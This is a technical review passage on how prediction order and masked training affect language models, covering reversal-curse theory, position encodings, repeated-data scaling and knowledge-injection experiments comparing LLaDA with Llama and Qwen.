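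*Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and found that training from right to left sometimes helps. It compared three pairs of causal models, two pairs with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Both models in a pair trained on the same 350 billion tokens of web text, seeing each token once, but one read them in reverse. The right-to-left models ended with a training loss 2.1% to 2.4% higher, which agrees with the forward advantage in GPT-2. However, they scored higher than the left-to-right models on 4 of 11 multiple-choice tests in all three pairs.

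A left-to-right model scores each answer $a$ by its probability after the question $q$, usually adjusted for the answer's length. A right-to-left model cannot do this directly because it predicts the question from the answer. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(a\mid q)=\frac{p(q\mid a)\,p(a)}{p(q)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues tried the full formula with and without an adjustment for length, and a third version that also drops $p(a)$, the probability of the answer on its own. The third version picks the answer that makes the question most probable. It had the best average score, and they used it for their main results.

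In their illustration, the question is "Who barks?" and the answer choices are "dog" and "cat". The language has one other word, "puppy", which is not a choice.

| Word | p(a) | p(q given a) | Product | p(a given q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| puppy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the last column. The left-to-right score favors "cat", 0.4 to 0.3, because "dog" and "puppy" split the probability of a dog equally. The full Bayes formula also favors "cat", 0.24 to 0.18, but the version without $p(a)$ favors "dog", 0.9 to 0.4.

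All the numbers in this example come from one consistent distribution, so the direction of prediction doesn't cause the improvement. A left-to-right model could get the same ranking by dividing $p(a\mid q)$ by $p(a)$, which gives 1.5 for "dog" and 0.67 for "cat". The results suggest something similar happened with the real models. The table shows results for one of the 2-billion-parameter pairs on the four tests where the right-to-left models did better, and on two others.

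| Test | Left to right | Right to left, without p(a) | Right to left, full formula adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 24.4% | 28.8% | 24.4% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 42.4% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.9% | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 28.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 34.6% | 34.4% | 33.1% |
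| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 74.5% | 57.1% | 70.8% |

With $p(a)$ restored, the advantage on TruthfulQA disappears, and two of the other three wins become losses. Without the length adjustment, the full formula loses on all four tests. TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to honesty because it checks whether a model prefers a true answer to a popular falsehood. Popular falsehoods may be common sentences regardless of the question, in which case dropping $p(a)$ would count against them whether the model runs left to right or right to left. Showing an effect of order would require scoring the left-to-right model in the same way.

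Zhang and colleagues also propose two explanations that do concern direction. One is that some computations are harder backwards, and the other is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the output once the input is known. To separate these from the scoring problem, they trained new models only on multiplications such as m × n = p, with factors of up to four digits, and asked them to pick the correct equation from four. The left-to-right model chose correctly 99.8% of the time, and the right-to-left model 59.7%.

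Several pairs of factors can have the same product, so the backward direction is less certain as well as harder to compute. Zhang and colleagues removed the uncertainty by scoring only one factor, given the product and the other factor. Accuracy barely changed, to 60.9%, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the computation. When they wrote the equations as p = m × n, the right-to-left model scored 100% and the left-to-right model 97.8%. Luo and colleagues object that rewriting an equation changes the statement, unlike reversing its tokens. That is a fair objection to comparing the two sets of equations, but within each set both models learned from the same strings. The experiment still shows that one direction can be much harder to learn than the other, at least in arithmetic.

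Multiple-choice tests can also miss the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared direct and reversed questions about facts that 13 language models had stored. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the models only had to recognise the answer among several options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Two models could therefore tie on MMLU or BrainBench and still differ greatly in what they can produce without being shown options.

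### Predictions that fit no single distribution

A forward and a backward model are separate networks, so their disagreement is unsurprising. But a single masked model can also contradict itself, as in the earlier "red sky" example. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why by counting the probabilities each kind of model predicts. If a text has two positions and each can hold one of two words, there are four possible texts, and three numbers fix their probabilities because the four must sum to 1. A causal model predicts exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model also makes the corresponding three predictions starting from the second word, and the resulting six numbers can conflict.

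Suppose the four texts are "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". With both positions blank, the model gives 0.5 to "brown" and 0.5 to "cats". It gives "cats" 0.6 after "brown" and 0.4 after "white". When the second word is filled in first, it gives "brown" 0.4 before "cats" and 0.5 before "dogs".

| Text | Scored from left to right | Scored from right to left |
|---|---|---|
| brown cats | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
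| brown dogs | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| white cats | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| white dogs | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

"Brown cats" is more probable than "white cats" in the first column but less probable in the second, even though each column adds up to 1 and looks like a sound distribution. If these were two competing answers to a question, both the model's choice and its confidence would depend on the scoring order.

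Adjusting the two predictions for blank texts would not help, because the other four already contradict each other. In any single distribution,

$$\frac{p(\text{cats}\mid\text{brown})\,/\,p(\text{dogs}\mid\text{brown})}{p(\text{cats}\mid\text{white})\,/\,p(\text{dogs}\mid\text{white})}=\frac{p(\text{brown}\mid\text{cats})\,/\,p(\text{white}\mid\text{cats})}{p(\text{brown}\mid\text{dogs})\,/\,p(\text{white}\mid\text{dogs})}.$$

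Here the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 0.67. This relation lets one calculate any of the eight conditional probabilities from the other seven and compare the result with the probability the model gives. Young and colleagues did this for 7,431 sets of four word pairs with RoBERTa, a masked model of the same type as BERT. In the larger version, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.2.

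They also tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to fill gaps of varying length. They obtained several predictions for the same MMLU question by hiding different parts of the prompt and supplying the hidden words as the start of the model's output. Two such predictions favoured different answers 14% of the time on average. Taking the most confident of several predictions improved accuracy, so the conflicting predictions held some useful information.

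RoBERTa and UL2 are not masked diffusion models. The counting argument also applies to LLaDA, which is one, but its contradictions could be larger or smaller. The contradictions come from imperfect learning, not from the objective itself. *DELA* (2026) proves that if every single-blank prediction matched the data exactly, and every text had nonzero probability, the predictions would determine one joint distribution. *DUEL* (2026) shows that the exact probability of a text under a real masked model depends on the rule that chooses which blanks to fill first, so the probability of an answer is defined only when that rule is specified.

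### Compute and repeated data

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 causal and 100 masked models with the same basic architecture, data and training settings. The two kinds differed only in their prediction target and access to later tokens. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 passes over 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text.

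| Training on 100 million tokens | Causal loss | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result over many passes | 3.71 (50 passes) | 3.55 (500 passes) |

After one pass over the data, the masked model had learned almost nothing. Its loss was close to 10.82, which is what a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give. After enough passes, it reached a lower loss than the causal model, and its lead is, if anything, larger than measured, because the masked loss is an upper bound on the true loss. The best masked model also did better on most of nine benchmarks, including a set of science questions (68.7% against 58.1%). But it used about 29 times as much computing power as the best causal model, which had begun to overfit, meaning its loss on new text rose with further training.

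Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the value of repeated data by a formula. With $U$ different tokens and $E$ passes, the training is worth as much as a single pass over

$$D'=U+U R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where $R$ indicates how many passes it takes before repetition loses most of its value. Their fits gave an $R$ of about 31 for causal models and 494 for masked ones. A hundred passes are then worth about 31 passes' worth of fresh text to a causal model and about 91 to a masked model. The computing power at which masked models draw level rises steeply with the amount of data, in proportion to $U^{2.17}$. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 150-fold, so masked training is least competitive where fresh text is plentiful.

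*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026), a small comparison, shows the same pattern within single training runs. Both models trained for 20,000 steps on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, or about 6.6 passes through the data, in 108 and 113 minutes. The causal model's loss on held-out text reached its minimum of 1.589 at step 14,000, after about 4.6 passes, and had risen to 1.622 by the end. The masked model's loss was still falling, from 3.491 at step 14,000 to 3.412 at step 20,000. Vicentino trained each model only once, and the masked model had 32% more parameters. The extra parameters probably don't explain why it had not started to overfit, because larger models usually overfit sooner.

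The advantage also appears in larger models. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on repeated web text. After 480 passes over 1 billion unique tokens, the masked model scored 33% on MMLU, against 29% for a causal model and 25% for guessing. They estimate that masked models need over 100 times as much training compute as causal models to reach their best performance.

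It is less clear that the gain comes from learning many orders. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained causal models on up to 16 orders of each text, and with 16 the loss came close to that of masked models. This supports their view that repeated text is useful because its order varies. But they produced the extra orders by randomly shifting tokens, typically by no more than about 15 places in a text of 2,048 tokens, so the text still ran roughly from left to right and was never reversed. Any random variation that makes a text harder to memorise may give the same benefit.

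Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found evidence for this simpler explanation. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Some of the causal models had a standard protection against memorising, either dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters small.

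| Model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Causal | 46.8% |
| Causal, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Masked | 48.1% |
| Causal, with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Causal, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens let a causal (left-to-right) model match the masked model, and dropout let it do better. Ni and colleagues found that both methods helped causal models but didn't close the gap. Their models trained on only a third as many different tokens, which favours masked training more strongly. The two studies leave open how much of the masked advantage would remain over a well-regularised causal model.

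### Which differences compute and repetition could explain

LLaDA's developers trained it under conditions that favour causal models. According to Ni and colleagues, models like LLaDA are typically trained on each text with only one random set of blanks. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier estimates that, on fresh text, masked models need up to 16 times as much compute to match a causal model's loss. Since LLaDA also had far less training data than Llama, Llama should answer more factual questions correctly even if order has no effect on what a model can store. Small experiments with many passes over the same text favour masked models instead, and a masked model's higher overall accuracy in them may reflect its tolerance for repetition.

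Neither factor explains why the causal model in Kitouni and colleagues' key-value test answered every forward question and no backward ones. It trained for as long as the masked model, and dropout and hidden inputs would not have trained it to predict backward, because they don't change the prediction targets.

Repetition can also distort confidence. Ni and colleagues followed a causal model through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and recorded the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice tests. Once it began to overfit, it gave lower probabilities to both the right and wrong options, but the gap between them kept widening. The model became better at choosing the right option while its loss on new text rose. Ni and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure had made it overconfident about some stretches of text. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore differ in calibration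 because one had made more passes over its data.

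## Why masked training can help with the reversed question

Masked training includes predicting a name from the words that follow it, which causal training does not. This seems to explain why masked models do better on backward questions, but the explanation is incomplete. From "Canberra is Australia's capital", a masked model learns to fill the blank in "\_\_\_ is Australia's capital". The backward question, "Australia's capital is \_\_\_", has the same clue and answer, but the blank comes after the clue, an order that the training sentence never produces. The masked loss doesn't guarantee that a network that can fill the first blank can also fill the second.

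*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, by Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), looks for the missing part of the explanation in the network's architecture. They call "\_\_\_ is Australia's capital" the forward prompt and "Australia's capital is \_\_\_" the reverse prompt. The answer to both is Canberra, so "forward" means only that the answer and the clue appear in the same order as in the training text.

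### Stored evidence and attention

Causal and masked models are both built from transformer layers. To fill a blank, such a layer gives every token in the text an attention score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights. Jeon and colleagues analyse a masked model with a single layer. The raw score of a candidate word $A$ at blank $i$ is

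$$z_i(A)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y(A,x_k),\qquad p_i(A)=\frac{e^{z_i(A)}}{\sum_C e^{z_i(C)}}.$$

$\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention weight from blank $i$ to the token $x_k$ at position $k$. $Y(A,B)$ comes from the model's parameters and measures how strongly a visible $B$ supports $A$ as the answer. A clue $B$ at position $j$ therefore adds $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y(A,B)$ to the score of $A$.

The stored evidence $Y(A,B)$ does not depend on position because most current models use a relative position encoding, in which the distance between two tokens changes the attention score but not what each token contributes. RoPE (rotary position embedding), which LLaDA and Dream use, does this by rotating vectors. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) changes the score by an amount proportional to the distance. Older models such as BERT use absolute encodings, which add a position vector to each token's own vector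 at the start, so a token's contribution depends partly on its position.

With a relative encoding, the forward and reverse prompts use the same stored number, $Y(\text{Canberra},\text{capital})$. Only the attention weight on "capital" differs between them.

### From a forward step to a reverse answer

Jeon and colleagues prove three results about this model. The first concerns storage. If the right answer is $A$ and the loss is $-\log p(A)$, the gradient for the evidence that $B$ gives to any word $C$ is

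$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y(C,B)}=\alpha_B\bigl(p(C)-\mathbf{1}[C=A]\bigr),$$

where $\alpha_B$ is the total attention on $B$. The gradient is negative for the right answer and positive for every other word. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises $Y(A,B)$ and lowers the evidence for all competitors. The attention weight affects the size of these changes but not their direction.

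Stored evidence is useless to the reverse prompt if the blank there pays no attention to the clue. The second result therefore compares the attention scores in the two prompts. A score is the product of a query vector, which belongs to the blank, and a key vector, which belongs to the clue. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the distance times a fixed frequency. Moving the clue to the other side of the blank reverses the rotation. If the clue is $\Delta$ tokens away in both prompts and the vectors have $D$ coordinates, the expected correlation between the two scores is, under certain statistical assumptions, at least

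$$\frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\Delta\,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s=10000^{-2(s-1)/D}.$$

At a distance of 10 tokens and with 64 coordinates, the two rotations differ by 20 radians (more than three full turns) for the fastest pair and by about 0.15 degrees for the slowest. The slow pairs give almost the same score on either side, and there are enough of them to keep the bound at 0.337 or more for every distance up to 50 tokens with vectors of 64, 128 or 256 coordinates. With ALiBi, the correlation is exactly 1 because the two scores differ only by a constant.

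The third result combines storage and attention. Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on the forward prompt and changes only the evidence that $B$ provides. The loss on the reverse prompt then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\alpha_B^{\text{fwd}}\alpha_B^{\text{rev}}\sum_{C}\bigl(p(C)-\mathbf{1}[C=A]\bigr)\bigl(q(C)-\mathbf{1}[C=A]\bigr),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for the forward and the reverse prompt. For the right answer both factors are negative, and for every other word both are positive. Every term in the sum is therefore positive, and the reverse loss falls even though the model has not trained on the reverse prompt. The result holds "to first order", meaning that the approximation is reliable for small steps.

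We can check this with a language of only three words, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "capital". The training text is "Canberra capital", the forward prompt is "\_\_\_ capital" and the reverse prompt is "capital \_\_\_". Suppose the blank's attention weight on "capital" is 0.6 in the forward prompt and 0.5 in the reverse one, with the rest on the blank itself. The probabilities before the training step are made up, and the step size is 1.

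| Candidate | Forward, before | Reverse, before | Change in evidence from "capital" | Reverse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 | 0.239 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.470 |
| capital | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.291 |

The change for "Canberra" is 0.6 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, and for "Sydney" it is −0.6 × 0.30 = −0.18. The formula predicts that the reverse loss will fall by

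$$0.6\times0.5\times(0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.5+0.2\times0.3)=0.183.$$

The actual fall, from $-\log 0.20$ to $-\log 0.239$, is 0.179. One step on the forward prompt therefore improves the prediction on the reverse prompt, but "Sydney" is still the most probable answer. If the attention weight on "capital" in the reverse prompt were only 0.05, the predicted fall would be a tenth as large.

### Why the causal model gets no such help

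When a causal model trains on "Canberra capital", it predicts "capital" from "Canberra". This raises $Y(\text{capital},\text{Canberra})$, but the reverse prompt depends on $Y(\text{Canberra},\text{capital})$. Because "capital" is not in the input when the model makes its prediction, the gradient for $Y(\text{Canberra},\text{capital})$ is exactly zero.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this asymmetry leads to the reversal curse in a one-layer causal model. Each fact consisted of two entities with a relation between them, each a single token. The training data gave some facts in both directions, from which the model could have learned that the two relations were inverses. It gave others in only one direction. For these, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but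 never rises above $1/M$ in the other, which is the probability of guessing it at random from the $M$ tokens in the vocabulary.

The proof assumes that the combined weights start at zero and that each entity is a single token. Zhu, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a 24-layer network based on GPT-2, which they trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The network learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing when tested on the 60 pairs in the direction left out of training. The weights for those missing directions stayed close to zero.

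A causal model might also fail because it does not know that "son" is the inverse of "father". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models trained from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", a causal model could answer questions like "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy under good training conditions, so it had learned the inverse relation. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the question also reversed the order of the names, while a diffusion model showed no such drop.

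The missing evidence is a consequence of the training data as well as the causal objective. Ma and colleagues, whose statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" let a causal model answer about half of reversed questions, also offer a theory of why they help. It relies on the tendency of gradient descent to settle on the simplest evidence matrix that fits the data, where "simplest" means the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). In a stripped-down version with one couple, the rows are the answers Alice and Bob, the columns are the clues Alice and Bob, and $r$ is the untrained evidence from Bob to Alice:

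$$\begin{pmatrix}0&r\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{without identity statements},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with them}.$$

The norm of the first matrix is $1+|r|$, which is smallest at $r=0$, so the model learns nothing about the reverse fact. The norm of the second is 2.24 at $r=0$ but only 2 at $r=1$, so the lowest-norm solution includes the reverse fact. The full proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions.

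Weight decay favours matrices of this kind, and in practice reverse accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on how strong the weight decay was. The identity statements also taught the model a false shortcut. With the plainest wording, it completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob" about 60% of the time.

### Changing only the position encoding

Jeon and colleagues tested their account on one-layer models and short strings. Each training string contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner somewhere to the right, and zeros everywhere else. The training data could include "dD0", "d0D" or "0dD", but never "Dd0". The masked models then had to restore the lowercase letter from the uppercase one, in the trained order and in the reverse order. The table gives their accuracy for strings of 10 and 20 characters, along with that of a causal model.

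| Model | Forward, length 10 | Reverse, length 10 | Forward, length 20 | Reverse, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Masked, absolute encoding | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The three masked models had the same objective, data and size, so the differences between them come from the position encoding. They rank in the order the theory predicts. Comparing RoPE with ALiBi is the cleaner test, because both keep position out of the stored evidence and differ only in how they direct attention. An absolute encoding changes both the attention scores and the contributions, so its poor result cannot show which change matters more.

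ALiBi may also have scored nearly perfectly because the network could not tell reversed strings from the originals. If ALiBi's adjustment depends on distance but not direction, a one-layer network treats a string and its mirror image identically. Jeon and colleagues caution that ALiBi could be worse than RoPE at tasks where order matters.

With RoPE, the model gave the right answer only about half the time, but not because it overlooked the clue. In every reverse prompt they checked, the uppercase letter received more attention than any other position. At length 10 its median weight was 0.59, compared with 0.10 if the model had spread its attention evenly. But the right answer $A$ must also beat every competitor $C$ once all the tokens have contributed:

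$$z(A)-z(C)=\alpha_B\bigl[Y(A,B)-Y(C,B)\bigr]+\sum_{k:\,x_k\neq B}\alpha_k\bigl[Y(A,x_k)-Y(C,x_k)\bigr].$$

The second term can outweigh the first. The training data also contained a strong competing pattern, in which every position to the right of an uppercase letter held a zero. Whenever training hid one of those positions, the model learned to predict a zero there, which is where the reverse prompt requires a letter.

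### The same signs in LLaDA and Dream

A proof about one layer does not necessarily hold for a network with dozens. Jeon and colleagues therefore fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on parent–child facts in one direction and looked for the effects the theory predicts. After training on sentences such as "Alice's child is Bob", they compared "\_\_\_'s child is Bob" with "Bob's parent is \_\_\_".

In both models, the attention scores on the clue in the two prompts were positively correlated. The gradients of the two losses pointed in broadly similar directions across all trainable parameters. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers only the stored evidence. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose during training, although in LLaDA it stayed below that of the forward answer. These patterns were weaker and less regular in Dream, perhaps because it began as a causal model.

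These measurements agree with the theory but do not show that shared storage causes the improvement in large models, because other mechanisms could also make the two gradients similar. A rising probability also does not mean that the model usually answers correctly. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA still fails on most reversed questions in some tests.

One of the assumptions behind the RoPE bound also fails in practice. It requires that, in every pair of coordinates, the clue's key vector vary at least as much along the direction of the query as across it. Jeon and colleagues found that only 55% to 57% of pairs met this condition in nine trained one-layer models. They derived a weaker condition that depends on a weighted total over all pairs, but did not verify it in trained models. The positive correlations they measured are better evidence than the bound that attention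 reaches the clue.

### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal states of trained networks and concluded that the networks store the two directions of a fact separately. A network's state when predicting B from A was far from its state when predicting A from B. Using a linear classifier, they also found no consistent transformation that turned a fact into its reverse.

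This is compatible with shared storage, because the two studies compare different things. In the one-layer formula, $Y(B,A)$ and $Y(A,B)$ are also separate numbers. The sharing is between "\_\_\_ is B" and "B is \_\_\_", which both have A as the answer and use $Y(A,B)$. The formula also explains why backward accuracy fell to zero when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A in training, because $Y(A,B)$ rises only when A is a target.

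Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with the simple theory. With three-token facts, a masked network answered backward questions reliably only when training hid B as well as A. BERT answered most backward questions about fictitious celebrities despite its absolute position encoding. BERT has many layers and had seen other facts in both orders, so it may have learned to reverse facts in a way that a one-layer model cannot. A relative encoding makes the transfer easier but is not necessary.

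### When reversal produces a falsehood

Evidence that ignores position can also support the wrong statement. Zhu, Huang and colleagues warn that a loss that treats both directions alike might teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". The problem is more serious for relations that hold only one way. A one-layer masked model that has learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" has stored evidence from "glon" to "femp". This evidence correctly favours "femp" in "glon are less dangerous than \_\_\_", but it also wrongly favours "femp" in "glon are more dangerous than \_\_\_". The words "more" and "less" add their own evidence, but in a single layer they cannot switch the evidence from "glon" on or off.

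Deeper networks can combine a name with its relation before choosing an answer, and Coda-Forno and colleagues' models never made this mistake when tested for it. Jeon and colleagues' theory covers only valid reverse questions, and does not explain how a network learns which relations it may reverse or when shared evidence leads to harmful reversals.

### Architecture as well as objective

Jeon and colleagues attribute the reversal advantage to a combination of random masking, attention to both sides of a blank, and token contributions that do not depend on position. Neither RoPE nor random masking is enough alone. Most modern causal models use RoPE and still show the reversal curse, and changing the position encoding while keeping the same masked training objective raised reverse accuracy from 11.5% to 99.8%.

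This makes the mixed architectures in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments a more serious concern. Comparisons of LLaDA with Llama and of Dream with Qwen don't have this particular problem because all four models use RoPE.

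## Teaching new facts to LLaDA, Llama and Qwen

Fine-tuning lets researchers teach the same new facts, in the same sentences, to models with very different pretraining. If the facts are invented or very recent, Llama's larger training set matters less because it cannot contain them. Two studies used this approach, called knowledge injection, to test whether LLaDA suffers from the reversal curse, and their results seem to conflict. LLaDA answered most backward questions correctly in one study, but in the other it failed on most of them and on many reworded forward questions.

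### Fictitious people and recent events

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, fine-tuned the chat versions of LLaDA-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two smaller causal models. They used three collections of text:

- 60 of Berglund and colleagues' sentences about fictitious people, half with the name first and half with the description first
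- 100 biographies of invented people, each six sentences long, with the name only in the first sentence
- the opening sections of 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025.

The models trained on the plain text, LLaDA with the masked loss and the others with the causal loss. They then answered questions without access to the text. For the biographies, a backward question listed three details and asked for the person's full name. For Wikipedia, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions in pairs, with the clue and answer of one question swapped in the other. A question counted as backward if its answer came before its clue in the article. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 11% and 24% on the Wikipedia questions.

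The score is the share of the words in the correct answer that appear anywhere in the model's answer, which can run to 128 tokens. This is lenient because it can give partial credit to wrong answers and doesn't penalize false additions. For example, one question asked for the dates of a hockey tournament, and the correct answer was "15 to 21 June 2025". Llama answered "6 to 13 June 2025", which earns 60% because it contains three of the five words. LLaDA gave the right dates and earned 100%, but it added that Malaysia had won the tournament, when the winner was New Zealand.

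| Model and training text | Name-first facts, forward | Name-first facts, backward | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, original text | 87.3% | 91.3% | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| Llama 8B, original text | 37.4% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, with paraphrases | 91.0% | 0.4% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
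| Qwen 7B, original text | 96.6% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 0.3% | 67.6% | 37.1% |

The paraphrases in the table change the wording of each text but keep its information in the same order. They more than doubled Llama's forward score on name-first facts but left its backward score near zero. Paraphrases that also rearranged the information raised Llama's backward score on Wikipedia to 62.8%, still well below LLaDA's score with the original articles alone.

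Some of LLaDA's lead on forward questions probably comes from overfitting in the causal models. Without paraphrases, Llama's accuracy rose early in training and then fell, while LLaDA's did not, much as in the pretraining runs on repeated text. Pan and colleagues also chose Llama's learning rate on paraphrased text, so it may not have suited the runs without paraphrases. They took each model's scores from the point in training where it did best on the test questions, which inflates the scores of all the models. None of this could explain the backward results on invented people, where Llama stayed close to zero with and without paraphrases.

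LLaDA's ability to write in any order can't have contributed much either, because in these tests it completed its answers from left to right in blocks of only four tokens.

### Restoring a masked passage from left to right

Pan and colleagues suspected that LLaDA's advantage came from its training objective, so they trained a causal model with a similar one. They call the method masked fine-tuning. The prompt contains a passage with some tokens replaced by a mask token, and an instruction to restore the original. The target is the complete passage. The share of masked tokens varies at random between 5% and 95%, and the positions change each time.

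With the earlier example, the prompt might contain "\_\_\_ is Australia's capital", and the model has to write "Canberra is Australia's capital". The loss is the ordinary causal loss with the masked copy $\tilde{x}$ added to the input. Leaving out the instruction and the end marker, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right].$$

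When the model predicts "Canberra", its input already includes "capital", unlike in ordinary causal training. The model still blocks input from later positions and writes from left to right. At test time it receives only the question, with no masked passage.

| Model and training on the original text | Name-first facts, backward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
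|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, with reversed copies | 12.5% | 1.1% | 60.9% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B, masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 4.3% | 0.3% | 67.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 7B, masked fine-tuning | 89.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |

The reversed copies keep each name intact. This method worked almost perfectly in Golovneva and colleagues' tests on made-up facts, but it achieved little here. Masked fine-tuning worked on all four causal models, although it didn't improve every score. On name-first facts, it lowered Qwen's forward score from 96.6% to 87.0%.

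Llama's high scores are partly due to the lenient scoring. When asked for the dates of the hockey tournament, the model recited the whole article, which contains the answers to many questions. But it still had to identify the right article from the clue in the question, which the ordinary version of Llama often could not do.

Two checks support the explanation that the later words in the prompt matter. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked passage with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning and the reversal curse returned, so a more varied prompt is not enough. When they left the passage in the prompt unmasked, the model could copy it, and the method failed completely.

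They also tried fixed masking rates, which had worked poorly for Kitouni and colleagues. Rates of 50% and 75% worked as well as a variable rate, both for LLaDA and for masked fine-tuning of Llama. Their explanation is that LLaDA needs a variable rate to learn to generate text, but can already do so by the time it is fine-tuned.

Answers to forward questions can improve even when the model has no access to later words. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the causal model Mistral 7B on technical manuals, little-known Wikipedia subjects and descriptions of fictitious companies. They replaced random tokens in the input but kept the original next-token targets, so the model never saw the same input twice. Another language model judged the answers.

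| Training of Mistral 7B | Average over four collections | Fictitious companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| Some input tokens masked | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Some input tokens replaced at random | 27.7% | 26.4% |

After ordinary training, Mistral named "Emily Carter", a former graphic designer, as the founder of one company. The founder in the training text was Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher, and the model trained on masked input answered correctly. Pulivarthi and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. They don't report testing backward questions, and their method gives no reason to expect improvement on them, because the input never includes a later clue when the model predicts an earlier name. A masked model's advantage on forward questions is therefore weak evidence about prediction order.

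Masked fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation per training step, because each example contains the passage twice. Pan and colleagues say it makes up for this by converging more than twice as fast as the other methods, but their fitted curves for Wikipedia do not support this. Llama with masked fine-tuning reached a higher final forward score than LLaDA but approached it more slowly, at a rate of 0.0032 per step compared with 0.0052 for LLaDA.

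These results separate the training objective from the decoding order better than any comparison of LLaDA with Llama. Both versions of Llama start from the same weights, learn from the same articles and write from left to right, but changing the training objective raises the backward score on Wikipedia from 28% to 93%. To retrieve these facts backwards, a model needs training in which the clue helps to predict the answer, but not a free decoding order or attention to both sides of a blank. The experiment did not measure confidence, so the role of decoding order in confidence remains open.

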